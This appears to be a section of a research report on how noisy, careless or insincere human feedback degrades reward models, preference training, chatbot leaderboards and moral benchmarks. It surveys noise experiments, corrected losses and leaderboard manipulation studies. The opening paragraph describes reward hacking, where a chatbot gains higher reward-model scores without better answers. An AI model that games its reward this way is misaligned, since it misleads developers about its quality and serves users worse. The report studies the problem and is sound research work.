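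Optimisation also favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the model scores one response in every 1,000 far too high and the rest accurately. A developer who picks the higher-scoring of two random responses will get an overrated one only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 raises this to about 63 per cent. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that optimisation amplifies the errors a reward model picks up from noisy feedback. The chatbot can then earn higher scores without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

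### Experiments with known amounts of noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added errors to preference data and measured how much they harmed the trained model's performance. The model was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters (tiny by current standards), and its tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in conversations. A larger model, itself trained on human preferences, picked the "correct" response in each pair. The team then introduced errors into a set share of these choices and trained T5-Large on the result with direct preference optimisation.

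The measure of success was the win rate, which is how often the larger model preferred the small model's new responses to its old ones. When fewer than 30 per cent of the choices were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the choices were wrong, but did harm at 50 per cent, when the choices contained no information.

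A random click picks the wrong option only half the time, so a 30 per cent error rate is equivalent to random answers from 60 per cent of respondents. In Lerner and colleagues' worst Mechanical Turk batch, 72 per cent of submissions were unusable. If those were all random and the other respondents made ordinary slips at the rate Clayton and colleagues found, about 40 per cent of the choices would be wrong. Crowdsourced data can therefore come close to the error rate at which performance falls steeply, but only when quality control has largely failed.

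Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error:

- reversals that were equally likely on every pair,
- reversals that were more likely when the two responses were close in quality,
- random mistakes in the scores behind each choice.

All three types of noise did about the same harm when equally common. The team concluded that the amount of noise matters more than the type. None of the three favoured a particular viewpoint or topic, so the conclusion does not extend to joke answers, answers from campaigns or answers copied from one chatbot.

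Filtering helped against the second and third kinds. Keeping only the pairs on which the larger model was at least 80 per cent confident improved the results, even though this removed more than half the data. Filtering did not help against evenly spread reversals, which were just as common among the confident pairs. The test also favoured filtering, because the confidence scores came from the same model that had defined the correct answers, whereas developers have no such model for contested moral questions.

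### How noisy real feedback is

It is hard to say where real datasets fall on this scale. In their work on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags doubtful labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; 39 per cent of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices published by Anthropic; and 48 per cent of SHP, which comes from Reddit votes.

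Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it will flag many sincere answers if people disagree or if the model predicts their answers poorly. A figure near 50 per cent for a two-way choice may mean only that the model could barely predict the votes, so these percentages do not measure the share of insincere or careless answers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of each respondent. The average was 0.65 in the MultiPref dataset and 0.62 in HelpSteer2. Most people in MultiPref scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4. If random clicking scores 0.5, sincere dissent could explain scores well below that, but carelessness alone would not, unless those people answered very few questions.

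### A training loss that allows for reversals

Chowdhury and colleagues changed the loss used in direct preference optimisation so that evenly spread reversals cancel out on average. If *L* is the usual loss for a recorded choice and *L*′ is the loss if the respondent had chosen the other response, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 10 per cent and the model currently assigns an 80 per cent chance of winning to the response a person really prefers. The table shows the loss for a correctly recorded choice and for a reversed one.

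| | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded correctly (nine times in ten) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Reversed (one time in ten) | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The average corrected loss is 0.22, the same as the usual loss would be if nobody's choice had been reversed. Training on the corrected loss therefore leads the model towards the true 80 per cent instead of the observed 74. Clayton and colleagues' correction for survey results uses the same idea, but here the developer applies it during training.

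To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs of reviews and reversed 40 per cent of the preferences at random to create noisy data. Another model then rated how positive the new reviews were. After 1,000 training steps, the average rating was 0.99 with clean data, 0.88 with noisy data and the usual loss, and 0.99 with noisy data and the corrected loss. When they trained a separate reward model first, the averages were 0.99, 0.78 and 0.94, in the same order.

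The benefit was smaller on real human feedback, where nobody knew the reversal rate. The team tried rates from 10 to 40 per cent on Anthropic's conversation data and got the best results with 10 per cent. At that setting, the corrected loss improved the win rate of Meta's Llama 2 7B by 51 per cent over its starting point, compared with 46 per cent for the usual loss.

The method assumes that every choice is equally likely to be reversed. In the drugs example, false answers had reduced support for frankness from 80 to 40 per cent. Correcting for a 10 per cent reversal rate would lower support to 37.5 per cent, strengthening the false preference against frankness.

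### Error rates that differ between answers

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated separate error rates for each response. They converted the ratings in three public datasets into good-or-bad verdicts, kept 5 per cent of the training verdicts as a clean sample, and reversed some of the rest, with some responses more likely to have their verdicts reversed than others. A small neural network learned to predict the error rates by comparing the noisy verdicts with the clean sample. They then used those rates in a corrected loss similar to Chowdhury and colleagues'.

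On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 65 per cent of the variation in the clean test verdicts with no correction for noise, 69 per cent with a correction for a single error rate, and 80 per cent with separately estimated error rates. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model also did better on a safety test called HarmBench than those trained with the uncorrected one. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.79 rather than 0.67, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70 rather than 0.52. The comparison does not include chatbots trained on entirely clean feedback, so it does not show how much of the damage the method repaired.

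The method also depends on a clean sample, and for contested moral questions someone has to decide what counts as clean. Pan and colleagues suggest using expert reviews or repeated judgments. One of their examples of noise involves a choice between a reply that offers practical help and one that offers sympathy. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so they treat the answers of people who value sympathy more as noise, though those people may be sincere. A correction based on a clean sample built on that assumption would train the model to ignore them.

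Noise-resistant methods can fail even when the right answer is certain. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on problems with checkable answers and found no safe level of wrong labels. When half the labels were wrong, every improved algorithm it tested did 3.1 to 7.3 per cent worse than the standard algorithm did with clean data.

### Votes in public chatbot rankings

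Public chatbot rankings are evidence about open voting by volunteers, although most of the votes are not about moral questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Researchers also use these votes to train and test reward models, so a false vote can affect those models as well as the ranking.

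Zhao and colleagues found that replacing 10 per cent of the votes with random ones could move a model by five places in the ranking. When they replaced 5 per cent, the three models they followed moved by one or two places, and at 1 per cent only one moved. Votes cast to promote a model had a larger effect overall, but small numbers of them had unpredictable effects. At 1 per cent, two of the promoted models rose by two or three places and the third fell by two.

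Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real votes are careless, and they doubted that disagreement between voters would reveal this. They asked four committed computer science students to judge essays by AI models, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was low, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27, so careless voters would be hard to distinguish from conscientious ones who also disagree this much.

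*RSI Arena* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common hasty votes are. It ran a similar site for four days, online and at a research conference, and counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers. It also excluded visitors whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 394 (23 per cent) did not count. In a later stage, only 9 per cent failed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. A site without such checks would have counted the hasty votes too, though these are not necessarily random, since a visitor can reject an obviously bad answer after one line.

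The top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes on Chatbot Arena, about two in 57,000, could change the leading model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes out of 57,477 or adding nine new ones could also change the leader.

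Both teams looked for the most influential votes after seeing all the data. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random instead, the overall order barely moved. Their result mainly shows that the two leading models were almost tied, which is a good reason to report a tie rather than a winner. Reversing the order of two neighbouring models by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average.

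Better data collection may help. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions, changing the top-ranked model took 46 reversals out of 3,355 votes, or 1.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain why this ranking was harder to change, although a wider gap between the top two models would have the same effect.

A model's developer has a motive to influence the model's rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) noted that Chatbot Arena told companies when testing of their models began and under which aliases. This may have made manipulation easier, but the paper did not study false votes.

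### Reward models, principles and benchmarks

A reward model trains on every false comparison, but each one usually has only a slight effect. The model also applies what it learns to new cases, so false answers about one drug may change how a chatbot discusses others. The false preference is hard to find because the model contains no written rule that someone could read and reject. It is equally hard to see how the model combines people's answers. An and Du describe training losses as implicit voting rules, which developers may adopt without considering whether they are fair.

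When principles are drawn from public votes, false answers matter only if they change whether a principle reaches the approval threshold. Suppose a principle needs 80 per cent support, and a tenth of all votes are random, with on average half of them in favour. A principle that 82 per cent of sincere voters support then gets only 78.8 per cent and fails. To pass, it would need the support of at least 83.3 per cent of sincere voters. Random votes cannot raise a principle with less than 80 per cent sincere support to the threshold, except by chance in a small sample.

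A false result in a vote on principles matters more than a single false comparison, because a principle can affect every conversation it applies to. People can read the finished list and object to an absurd or unpopular principle, but they are much less likely to notice a principle that is missing because careless voters kept it just below the threshold.

A benchmark of human moral verdicts can influence which model a developer releases, though it does not change a model directly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 50 of its verdicts are wrong because many respondents copied their answers from the same chatbot. Model M gives the chatbot's answer to those 50 questions and disagrees with the public on 30 others. Model N agrees with the public on the 50 and disagrees on 40 others. Model M scores higher on the benchmark, 970 to 910, even though Model N agrees with the public on 960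 questions and Model M on only 920.

| | Real agreement with the public | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 92% | 97% |
| Model N | 96% | 91% |

A developer who trusted the benchmark would choose the wrong model. If the 50 errors had been spread at random, they would have lowered both scores by about the same amount and probably left N ahead.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different groups of annotators could disagree widely about individual answers and still rank six models in the same order, because the gaps between the models were large enough. A stable ranking therefore does not prove that the verdicts behind it are sound. A developer who trains on the individual verdicts, as Delphi's developers did with ETHICS, will get different data depending on who supplied them.

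### Real insincere answers

None of these training experiments traced insincere answers from real people to a deployed chatbot. Gao and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues, and the CleanRM team all created the errors themselves, which let them measure the damage precisely. But reversing labels by computer does not reproduce how a joker or campaigner would choose which answers to falsify. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on real feedback, but they did not know which answers were false or why.

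Among studies of real moral judgments, the one by Ghafouri and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect on a trained model, but it did not include training. They filtered the PluriHarms respondents and left open whether this would produce a better reward model. They recommend checking whether answers reflect real preferences before training on them, and excluding or giving less weight to those that do not.

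A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on all the answers and another on only the answers from respondents who passed checks unrelated to their moral views. A third copy, trained after removing the same number of people at random, would show how much of any difference came from having less data. New respondents, carefully screened, could then compare the three models' answers without knowing which model gave each one. The developer would need to look at each topic separately, since an overall score could hide a reversal like the one in the drugs example. The developer would also need a record of who gave each answer, and *Whose Gold?* reports that this information had been discarded from two of the four datasets it examined.
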